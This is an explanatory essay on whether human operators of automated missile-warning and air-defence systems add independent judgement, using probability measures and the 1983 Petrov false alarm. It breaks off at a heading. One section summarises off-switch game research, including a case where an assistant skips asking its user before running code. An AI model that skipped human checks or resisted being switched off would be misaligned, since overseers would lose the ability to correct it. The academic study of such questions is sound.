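# Decider or actuator: what a human operator's own information adds to automated warning and air defence

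## What separates a human who decides from one who only executes?

Armed forces rely on automated systems to detect attacks and fight them off. Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to detect and report missile attacks. Air-defence systems track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Decision-support systems, which are newer, analyse data and recommend or rank actions. In many cases a person has to act before the machine's output takes effect. For example, an officer confirms an alarm, a sailor turns a firing key, or an analyst approves a target. Officials and companies often describe that person as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes, but a safeguard has to add something. One plausible account is that the operator knows something relevant that the machine's output does not contain, and can act on it.

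One way to test whether an operator decides is to imagine replacing them with a relay, an electrical switch that closes whenever the machine recommends action. If no outcome would change, the operator is an actuator, a person whose action follows from the machine's output. (In engineering, an actuator is the part that turns a signal into movement.) If some outcome would change because of what the operator knows or how they judge, the operator is a decider. These two labels are used for convenience and are not established terms. Most writers discuss the difference as "rubber-stamping" or, in debates about weapons, as a lack of meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough information, time and authority to govern a use of force.

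The substitution test can also be written compactly. Let m be the machine's output, h whatever the operator brings to it, and g(m, h) the resulting action. The operator is an actuator if, for each m, the action is the same whatever h is, and a decider if, for at least one m, a difference in h changes the action. Plain obedience is the simplest case of being an actuator, but a person ordered to ignore every alarm below 80 per cent confidence is one too, since a relay with a threshold could do the job. The responsibility score measures, from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in outcomes that m does not determine.

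The test has to cover situations that might arise as well as those that did. An officer who has confirmed four hundred alarms in a row is still a decider if she would have refused the next one on learning that a technician had left a test tape running. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the roles people play in AI systems, makes a similar point about a supervisor who watches the system and leaves it alone: the watching changes nothing on that occasion, but the supervisor would have vetoed a defective output. Random error does not make an operator a decider. An exhausted operator who hits the wrong key changes the outcome, but fatigue is neither information nor judgement. The term "decider" also implies no praise, since a decider can overrule a machine that was right.

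Campaigners against autonomous weapons used almost the same example early on. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by the British non-profit Article 36 for delegates to a UN weapons convention, describes a person who presses a "fire button" each time a light comes on, "without having any other information", and says that such a person does not exercise meaningful control. A later paper, Article 36 (2016), describes a person who presses the button "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

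Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, accept the example but warn against stretching it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range sees the target only through sensors and computers, but hardly anyone would call that pilot a button-pusher. They explain that the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation. This is a little inconsistent with an earlier passage in the same paper, where the pilot decides entirely on what machines supply. The explanation is more convincing than the earlier passage. Without knowledge of the mission, the rules of engagement and the whereabouts of friendly aircraft, the pilot would have very little except a light and a button. The pilot would still have to use judgement, because two pilots with identical facts may differ over how sure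 they need to be before firing.

### Holding the last stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system's level of automation has to be described separately for each stage.

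In a hypothetical coastal battery, a radar picks up an echo, and a computer works out its speed, height and heading and labels it an incoming missile. Software then selects an interceptor and a moment to fire. A sailor sees the word FIRE and a countdown on a screen and turns a key. Nothing can launch without that key, so the sailor fully controls the last stage. But the other three stages are automated, and a relay in the sailor's place would have turned the key at the same moment.

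Giving the sailor the third stage as well may change less than expected. Suppose the screen now offers both "fire" and "hold", but standing orders require the crew to fire on any track labelled "hostile". The sailor formally makes the choice, but once a track has that label, the orders allow only one option.

A person can also decide without controlling the last stage. Article 36's 2013 briefing discusses sensor-fused weapons, which a commander aims at an area and which then strike the first object there whose heat signature matches a programmed pattern, which could be a school bus. The commander cannot intervene after launch, but may know beforehand that a bus uses the road at that hour and may choose another place or time. The substitution test therefore applies to one post and one decision at a time. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that meaningful human control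 concerns the processes and rules that people set, and never meant that a person had to trigger every shot. On that view, the person at the console might be an actuator while those who wrote the rules remain deciders.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a "human in the loop" acts only after a person approves, while one with a "human on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux explain the difference in causal terms. In their account, a person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can halt or alter it. The distinction falls between levels 5 and 6 on the automation scale of Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto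 it. If the operator does nothing, a weapon system therefore fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

That is a large practical difference, and armed forces have been moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts how General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, told senators in 2020 that some systems had to make this change to keep up. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that don't need a person to press a button for each target. People decide when to switch these systems on, and supervise them in case they have to switch them off.

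The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't tell us what the person knows. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become, and they add that two people in the same causal position may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. DiNapoli says the concept sets no standard of quality, so a person asleep at the controls still counts. The sailor with the FIRE screen and a captain who has just spoken to the approaching pilot by radio are both in the loop. An actuator on the loop could be replaced by a relay that never has to do anything, so the post could just as well be left empty.

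A person's position relative to the loop depends on where one draws it. DiNapoli's example is a car with adaptive cruise control, whose driver is in the loop of driving but on the loop of keeping a safe distance. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, also find confusion between a loop that keeps a person informed and one through which the person sends instructions back. A decider needs some information and some control. An officer who receives a copy of every alert but cannot stop the response lacks control, while the sailor has control but lacks information.

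### Four kinds of independent information

Independent information is anything relevant that the operator knows and the machine's output does not already contain. A second screen adds none if the same radar feeds both. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who looks at the scan and knows the patient's history could have, but a surgeon who sees the edge of a tumour only through a computer overlay could not. Long service with one machine can make it harder to tell whether an operator's judgement is independent. They describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning system's predictions, even when she overrides it.

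The information an operator might have falls roughly into four kinds. The simplest is a reading from another sensor. For example, a warning computer might report a missile climbing from a known launch site while a separate radar, not linked to that computer, covers the same stretch of sky and shows nothing.

Political or operational context is less direct. A border post receives an alert that six military aircraft are approaching in formation. The duty officer remembers from the morning briefing that a neighbour's squadron is due home from a joint exercise around this time. The radar data and the label "military" are both correct, but the officer also knows why the aircraft are there.

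An operator may also know the machine's faults. Suppose a technician has worked three night shifts since a software update and has seen the system report ghost aircraft at every sunrise. At dawn on the fourth day, it reports two aircraft. The technician has good reason to give the report less weight, even with no evidence about the sky that morning.

The cost of each kind of error has no bearing on whether the alarm is true, and it can still change the right response. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, F the cost of shooting down an innocent one, and M the cost of letting an attacker through. Shooting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p exceeds F / (F + M). If the designers treated the two errors as equally bad, the system recommends fire above 0.5. Now imagine a battery commander who knows that the depot under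 protection is empty and that an airliner is due on the same route, and who reckons a wrongful shot nine times as costly as a missed attacker. The threshold rises to 9/10. At p = 0.7 the machine recommends fire and the commander should hold, though the two agree about the probability. (If the machine's 0.7 leaves out the airliner's timetable, the commander has a reason to lower p as well.)

Any of this knowledge can be false or out of date. The squadron may have landed an hour ago, and a contact on the fourth morning may be real even if those on the previous three were ghosts. The operator's information can also stop being independent of the computer's. Once engineers connect the separate radar to the warning computer, the output already includes the radar's readings, so the operator adds less by checking one against the other.

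### Time, authority and willingness to dissent

Knowing something is one of several conditions for deciding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) write that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is the condition that concerns information, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes it as knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. For a military operator, the other three conditions largely mean having time, authority and the willingness to dissent.

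However much an operator knows, they can have too little time to use it. DiNapoli describes C-RAM, a US Army gun system that detects, tracks and fires on incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that, according to a former operator, the task approaches the limit of what people can react to.

An operator has authority when their refusal takes effect. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reported feelings, so they do not establish that the participants knew less. They are weak evidence that authority and information are hard to separate in practice, since a person who cannot change anything has little reason to seek information.

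The person also has to be willing to contradict the machine. Kania (2018) argues in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that having a human nominally in the loop is not enough, and credits the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's handling of a false missile alarm in 1983 to his readiness to question the system.

People disagree about how much an operator must know. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They ask instead that commanders have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, which is the concern of most legal rules on human judgement in weapons. The substitution test sets a different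 standard, under which a single fact can be enough to make an operator a decider if it is the right fact and arrives in time.

### Four questions for each case

Applying the test to a real incident means answering four questions.

1. What did the machine report? The exact output matters (a raw track, a label, a probability, a recommendation), because it fixes what counts as independent.
2. What did the person know, or what could the person have learned? A fact in the operator's head differs from one on an unread display, and both differ from one that another unit had and never passed on.
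3. What was the person free to do? This takes in the minutes or seconds available, the orders in force, and whether a refusal would have stopped anything.
4. What happened?

The outcome is usually the best documented of these and the easiest to misread. An operator with no independent information may hold fire out of confusion and turn out to be right, while another may have an excellent reason to doubt an alarm that is real. Nobody can rerun the incident with a relay in the operator's place, either. The evidence for what an operator would have done otherwise comes from logs, orders and testimony, and witnesses generally testify after they have learned the outcome.

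## How can the human's own contribution be measured?

Several methods from probability theory can estimate what an operator added to a machine's output. The simplest is Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

### One alarm and one phone call

In an invented example, the chance that a missile attack is under way in any given hour is one in a million. The warning system raises the alarm in 99 per cent of attacks and in 0.1 per cent of hours without one. If the alarm goes off, how likely is an attack?

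Over a billion hours there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about a million false alarms in the quiet hours. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so the chance of an attack is still only about 0.1 per cent. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099

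Further evidence is easier to add when the chance of an attack is expressed as odds. The alarm is 990 times more likely in an attack than in a quiet hour (0.99 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. Suppose the duty officer then telephones a radar station that has no connection to the warning system, and its crew sees an empty sky. If an empty sky is 50 times more likely when the alarm is false than when it is real, the odds fall by a factor of 50, and the chance of an attack drops to about 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000.

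Whether that changes what anyone does depends on the threshold for acting. If standing orders are to wake the head of government whenever the chance of an attack exceeds one in 10,000, the alarm alone would be enough to do so, and the phone call reverses the decision. If the threshold is one in a hundred, nobody wakes the head of government with or without the call, which only reassures the officer.

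The officer may also know something that changes the starting probability of an attack, and such independent information can support an alarm as well as count against it. One in a million might be right for a peaceful hour, but an officer who has heard that a hostile power is evacuating its cities might put it at one in a thousand. The same alarm would then raise the probability to about 50 per cent, and the same empty sky would lower it only to about 2 per cent.

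### Telling targets from noise

Bayes' rule deals with one piece of evidence at a time. To compare a person with a machine over many cases, researchers use signal detection theory, long used in radar research and psychology. In this theory, every track gets a score for how closely it resembles a missile. Real missiles score higher on average than birds and airliners, but each group's scores form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the scores are useless. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, a detector with a d′ of 1 classifies about 69 per cent of tracks correctly, and one with a d′ of 3 about 93 per cent.

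The imaginary warning system above has a d′ of about 5.4, which is excellent. It still raises a thousand false alarms for every real one, because attacks are so rare.

Sensitivity is separate from the response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports a target. Two equally sensitive detectors can therefore disagree about many tracks if their criteria differ. The battery commander's threshold, F / (F + M), can be restated as a response criterion, where F is still the harm from a wrongful shot and M the harm from a missed attacker. If P is the share of tracks that are targets, the best policy is to fire when the evidence would be more than ((1 − P) / P) × (F / M) times as likely if the track were a target as if it were harmless.

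When a person and a machine observe unrelated features of a track, the highest sensitivity (d′) they can reach together is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. A machine with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 can reach about 2.24, which is 12 per cent more than the machine alone. If the machine improves to 3, the pair can reach about 3.16, so the same person adds only about 5 per cent.

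### The responsibility score

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University turned this idea into a score. The score uses entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. If an operator fires at half of all tracks, and an observer knows nothing else, each decision is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has an entropy of 1 bit. If the operator always fires, the decision is fully predictable and the entropy is 0. If the operator fires at 8 per cent of tracks, the entropy is about 0.40 bits.

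Now let the observer see the machine's output before guessing what the operator will do. The unpredictability that remains is the conditional entropy. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the responsibility score as

H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is the human's action, Y is the machine's output, and H stands for entropy. If the machine's output always gives away the operator's action, the score is 0. If it gives no clue, the score is 1. (To calculate the top line, take the joint entropy of X and Y and subtract H(Y). The expanded formula in their later experimental paper subtracts H(X) by mistake.)

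They apply the score to an imaginary weapon that detects objects, classifies each one as a target or as noise, and attacks if the operator decides it should. A fifth of the objects are targets. The operator and the machine observe uncorrelated features, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The operator also knows how reliable the machine is and combines the two sources optimally.

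Once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the score falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero, even though the operator makes the final decision on every shot and can overrule the machine. In this model, the score is low because following the better detector is rational, not because the operator is lazy or under pressure. When person and machine are equally sensitive, the score is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

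The score rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the score is below 10 per cent if their response criteria are similar, but 40 to 50 per cent if the criteria differ more than tenfold. Suppose the designers mainly feared missing attackers, while the operator mainly fears killing civilians. The machine's evidence threshold for the label "target" is then lower than the operator's, so the operator has reason to rely more on their own observation.

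Douer and Meyer also find that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can produce the same score. In their model, the operator makes the same choice from the same information under both arrangements. The model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover cases in which the operator has no chance to respond and the default takes effect.

The score also depends heavily on what Y includes. In the weapon example, Y is only the label, "target" or "noise". In the general formula, Y includes everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. An operator who consistently interprets the machine's sensor data better than the software does would score above 0 in the first version and exactly 0 in the second. The second version is closer to the substitution test, since engineers could in principle program a relay with the operator's better rule.

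### Why a random veto scores as well as an informed one

Suppose a machine examines 1,000 tracks and flags 100 as hostile. Of those 100, 80 are attackers and 20 are airliners. The other 900 tracks are harmless, and no operator fires on them.

One operator approves all 100 flagged tracks. Anyone who sees the flags can predict every shot, so the score is 0. A second operator knows the flight schedules and vetoes the 20 airliners. This operator fires at 80 of the 1,000 tracks, so H(X) ≈ 0.402 bits. Given the flags, there is no uncertainty about the unflagged tracks and 0.722 bits of uncertainty about each flagged track. Since a tenth of the tracks are flagged, H(X | Y) ≈ 0.072 bits, and the score is 0.072 / 0.402, or about 0.18.

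A third operator vetoes 20 flagged tracks at random. The numbers in the formula are the same, and so is the score.

| Operator | Vetoes | Responsibility score | Airliners hit | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 fewer than the others (none) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Knows the flight schedules | 20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes at random | 20 | 0.18 | 16 on average | 16 on average |

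The score measures how much the operator's actions depart from the machine's output, so random actions can raise it as much as informed ones. It can also understate the operator's contribution. An operator who vetoes only one flagged track out of the 100 scores about 0.02, even if that track was an airliner with 300 people on board. For a warning officer who has never recommended retaliation, the score is undefined, because H(X) is 0 and the formula divides by it.

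So one also has to measure what the operator's information is worth. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a standard definition from decision theory, in which the value of information is the expected payoff of a rational agent who has it minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it.

If an operator loses one point for each wrongful shot and each missed attacker, one who approves everything loses 20 points, the informed operator loses none, and the random one loses 32 on average. Compared with approving everything, knowing the schedules saves 20 points, and vetoing at random loses another 12 on average.

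The operator's information should be measured against the best choice available without it. Suppose hitting an airliner loses nine points instead of one. Approving everything then loses 180 points, but never firing would miss 80 attackers and lose only 80, so nobody should fire on the machine's flag alone. Measured against never firing, the informed operator saves 80 points rather than 180. An operator who vetoes at random loses 160 points, which is better than approving everything but worse than never firing. Comparing a human operator with a badly set machine credits the human with preventing errors that a different setting would also have prevented.

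### When the machine already has the information

An operator's information can be valuable on its own but add almost nothing to the machine's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call the added value marginal value. They calculate it for an AI system that advises a person, but the definition also works for an operator. The operator's marginal value is the value of the operator's and machine's information together minus the value of the machine's information alone.

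The human's own contribution can be very large. In one example, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent. Two flags could therefore justify treatment even if one would not.

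The result depends on that independence. Amin and colleagues model the world as a pool of equally informative cues. The person and the machine each hold some of these cues and report their average. The overlap coefficient is the share of the machine's cues that the person also holds, and Amin and colleagues prove that the machine's marginal value falls as this overlap rises.

Swapping the roles in this calculation shows how much the operator adds to the machine. Suppose the machine has 20 cues, the operator has 5, and background knowledge is worth another 5. If they share no cues, adding the operator's report cuts the expected squared error by about 17 per cent. The cut is 7 per cent if they share two cues, less than 1 per cent if they share four, and zero if they share all five.

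The figure for four shared cues is low, even though the operator still has one new cue, because the operator reports an average in which the four old cues outweigh the new one. If the operator passed on only the new cue, the error would fall by nearly 4 per cent. In practice, "the radar at the northern station shows nothing" is likely to be more useful than "I think this one is false".

Connecting more data to a machine tends to reduce what the operator can add. Amin and colleagues show that as a machine takes in more cues from a fixed pool, the share of the machine's cues that the person already knew stays about the same, but the machine has a growing share of the person's cues. In the end, the operator can add only cues from outside the pool, such as a phone call or a remark at the morning briefing.

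An explanation of the machine's output doesn't add to the operator's own information. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve a rational agent's decisions if it is calculated entirely from data and a prediction the agent already has. Real people may still benefit, because an explanation can draw their attention to something they overlooked in the data. But a display that lists the reasons for a "hostile" label should not count as a second source of information.

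People may treat two reports as independent when they rest on the same evidence, an error called correlation neglect. In the earlier example, the warning officer's alarm meant a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose a second screen shows the same satellite data in another format, and the officer takes it for a separate system that agrees with the first. Multiplying the odds by 990 a second time would give a chance of about 49.5 per cent, but the true figure is still 0.1 per cent because the second screen adds no new evidence.

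Advice can be worse than no advice for a person who makes this error. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a machine always helps such a person if less than half of its cues overlap with the person's own. When more than half overlap, a weak machine does harm, because the person counts the shared evidence twice and gains little new information. When three quarters overlap, the machine helps only if its precision exceeds half of the combined precision of the person's own signal and the background knowledge. A machine that keeps improving eventually does better alone than as an adviser to this person, which would never happen if the person combined the reports correctly.

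This is a reason to keep sources visibly separate and not to think that a person in the loop can do no harm. But it assumes that the person neglects the overlap completely, and real operators may allow for some of it.

### The same question from the machine's side

AI safety research on when a machine should let a person stop it reached a similar result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. It aims to maximise the person's payoff but is uncertain what that payoff would be.

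Suppose the robot assigns a 90 per cent chance to a payoff of +10 and a 10 per cent chance to a payoff of −50. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching off has a payoff of 0. If the person knows which case it is and switches the robot off only when the payoff would be −50, deferring to the person has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain of 5 over acting at once comes entirely from the cases in which the person prevents a loss of 50.

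Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it whenever the robot's information leaves open whether the action is good or bad. They compare this with the theorem that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. The gain disappears if the robot's information already determines the payoff, or if the person chooses at random, since a random veto cancels good and bad actions alike.

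Most people are somewhere between all-knowing and random. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −50, deferring to a person who errs at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, is no longer worthwhile once that rate exceeds about 36 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, which is more favourable to the human. Their example of someone who should not get an off switch is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

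In the original game, the person knows everything the robot does. An operator at a console usually doesn't, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They call the person's observations redundant if those observations add nothing to what the machine has observed about the situation. The machine can then do as well as possible without ever deferring. If the machine's observations are redundant instead, it can do as well as possible by always deferring. This holds even if neither knows the whole situation.

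More often, the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always asks first, the person does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, where a mistake can lose 5 points.

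So even a person with useful private knowledge need not approve everything. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which the machine should defer less often when the person is given more information. Their model, like the original, includes no penalty for consulting the person. In air defence an answer takes seconds that the crew may not have, so the case for deferring is weaker than in the model. But the model also assumes that machine and person have the same goals. If a designer has given the machine the wrong goal, a person's veto may be worth more than the machine calculates.

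### From averages to a single night

The responsibility score is an average over many cases, which must be of the same kind. Douer and Meyer assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't drift, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record would reveal them. An operator who is tired, still learning or losing trust in the machine violates the first assumption. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, where there have been many false alarms but no real missile attack to compare them with.

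The weapon example also assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows the machine's error rates. The formula doesn't need this assumption, because researchers can apply it to what operators actually do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports that the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's behaviour in the laboratory.

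Entropy cannot be calculated for a single past event, because one event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. The first compares three estimates of the probability that a signal is real: one from the machine's output alone, one from the operator's observation alone, and one from both together. The operator's share is larger when the combined estimate is further from the machine's and closer to the operator's. The distance between estimates is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second measure is how reasonable the operator's action was, given everything the operator knew at the time.

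In the worked example, a fifth of all events are real signals, and missing one is the worst mistake. The machine has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the operator 1.5. The machine reports a signal, which on its own would mean a 72 per cent chance that the signal is real. The operator's observation on its own would mean a 1 per cent chance. Together they give 8 per cent. The operator is the less sensitive detector but contributes 79 per cent of the information in this case, because the operator's observation was unusually clear.

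The operator rejects the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. The decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because the expected payoff was +7.6 for rejecting the alarm and −8.4 for accepting it. An operator who rejects alarms in this situation will be wrong 8 per cent of the time.

This approach usefully separates the quality of a decision from its outcome, but its measures are less precise than their decimals suggest. The reasonableness mark depends on the units of the payoffs. In one close call, Douer and Meyer give the slightly worse option a mark of 78 per cent, but multiplying every payoff by ten would cut it to less than 10 per cent without materially changing the decision.

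The measure of the operator's share also gives odd results when the probabilities are tiny. It puts the share of the duty officer who telephoned the radar station at about 87 per cent, even though the alarm was much stronger evidence than the phone call. The alarm multiplied the odds by 990, while the call divided them by only 50. The officer's share is high because the final estimate is close to zero, as it would have been from the officer's observation alone.

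The result also depends on how often a particular radar crew would see an empty sky during a real attack, which an investigator would have to guess because nobody keeps statistics on it. If an empty sky were 5 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, rather than 50 times, the chance of an attack after the phone call would be about 0.02 per cent instead of 0.002 per cent, and the officer's share would fall from 87 per cent to about 59 per cent.

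## What did Stanislav Petrov know that the Soviet warning system did not?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the centre that received the warning, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and journalists and film-makers have since called him the man who saved the world.

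Nearly all the evidence about what Petrov knew comes from interviews he gave years later. The incident became public only in the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, described it. A log written that night would be better evidence, but Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling it in at the time, according to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal. The fullest reconstruction is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which also relies on interviews with Petrov. A case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, draws on Hoffman's book.

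### The night at Serpukhov-15

Soviet ground radars could detect American warheads once they had risen above the horizon, which left the leadership up to 15 minutes to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that a new satellite system, Oko ("eye"), was supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes by detecting the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. *Russia's Missile Defenses Eroding* (Hoffman, 1999) reports that the satellites had been on station for only about a year, and that seven of the planned nine were in orbit. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against the black of space.

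Petrov was on duty at the system's control centre, Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he describes a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". Most accounts report five missiles, but The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, also based on an interview with him, reports six, with one followed by five more.

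The accounts disagree about whether Petrov's job included judging the alarm. He told the BBC that his instructions were to go by the computer's readings, and the Sun Journal reports that he had written the emergency protocol himself. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, says that he had to report any alarm and that the main warning centre above him was responsible for analysing it. But Forden and colleagues write that his own centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them. Judging the alarm was therefore part of his job if Forden and colleagues are right, but if the PIR Center is right, the army had designed his post for an actuator and he went beyond it.

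Either way, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. In one interview he said that he called two minutes after the alarm, while Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says only that he decided in less than five minutes. Some versions leave out the call; the Arms Control Association, for example, writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Petrov told the BBC that 23 minutes later he realised nothing had happened.

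Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The researchers call this a guess, but Petrov said the secret Soviet investigation also blamed a reflection. Petrov did not know about this effect that night, so his reasons for doubting the alarm were less direct.

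### His reasons for doubt

Petrov's best-attested reason for doubting the alarm is the small number of missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, he had heard repeatedly that an American strike would be massive. Forden and colleagues and the Sun Journal both report that five missiles therefore made no sense to him, though he does not give this reason in his BBC interview. The computer could count launches, but its output contained nothing about American war plans, which are part of the operational context described earlier.

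The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm, but not conclusive. Chatham House notes that Soviet leaders had worried since 1981 about a sudden strike to destroy them, and such a strike might have begun with only a few missiles. Chatham House also points out that engineers could program a warning system to account for the number of missiles. A relay set to ignore alarms of fewer than fifty missiles would have ignored this one. But the computer evidently had no such rule, so Petrov's own reasoning about the number added something to the warning.

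Petrov also gave the lack of confirmation from ground radar as a reason for his decision. *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that he told the Associated Press this, and adds that he considered the radars more reliable than the satellites. But the radars can't have helped him much when he decided. A missile from Montana would have taken roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could have detected it only in the last 15 or so. Two to five minutes after launch, they would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. In the invented example of the officer who telephones a radar station, an empty sky was 50 times more likely if the alarm was false. Here the ratio was close to 1, so the lack of radar confirmation barely changed the odds. It became informative only about ten minutes after Petrov had reported.

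His accounts of the visual check are less consistent. A separate group of operators also watched the American missile fields. Petrov told the BBC that they had registered no missiles but were only a support service. According to Chatham House, poor weather made a visual check impossible. The lack of any visible exhaust gave Petrov a strong reason to doubt the alarm if the operators had a clear view of the missile fields, and no reason if they couldn't see them.

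The PIR Center complains that Petrov said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' reports, and in others that the operators' failure to confirm the alarm helped him decide. Both could be true, since the reports could have influenced him even if he was not supposed to use them. The PIR Center's own account is also questionable, because it says that the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident, while the Sun Journal reports that he left the military in 1984, about nine years before the story came out.

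Petrov also knew the warning system from working on it. He helped build it, according to the Christian Science Monitor, and had spent several weeks debugging its main computer, according to Chatham House. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances. Chatham House similarly reports that the console showed a "3", the highest reliability rating, which the system should not have been able to give in those conditions.

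Petrov took the "highest" rating as a sign of a fault, whereas an officer who knew only what the rating meant would have taken it as a reason to believe the alarm. The knowledge behind Petrov's judgement is the clearest case of independent information in the story, because nobody could have got it from the screen alone. It was still fairly general, since he had never seen sunlight produce a false launch, while the technician in the earlier example had seen ghost aircraft at sunrise three times.

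Some of the evidence supported the warning. According to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with Forden and colleagues' explanation of the false alarm, which depends on one satellite's line of sight.

Petrov also often mentioned a gut feeling, and it is unclear whether fear of starting a war was part of it. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes him as telling himself, "I won't be the cause of World War III." In the 2015 interview he said he'd had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. By that account he was judging only the probability of an attack, not weighing the consequences of a mistake as in the WGBH version.

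### How sure he was

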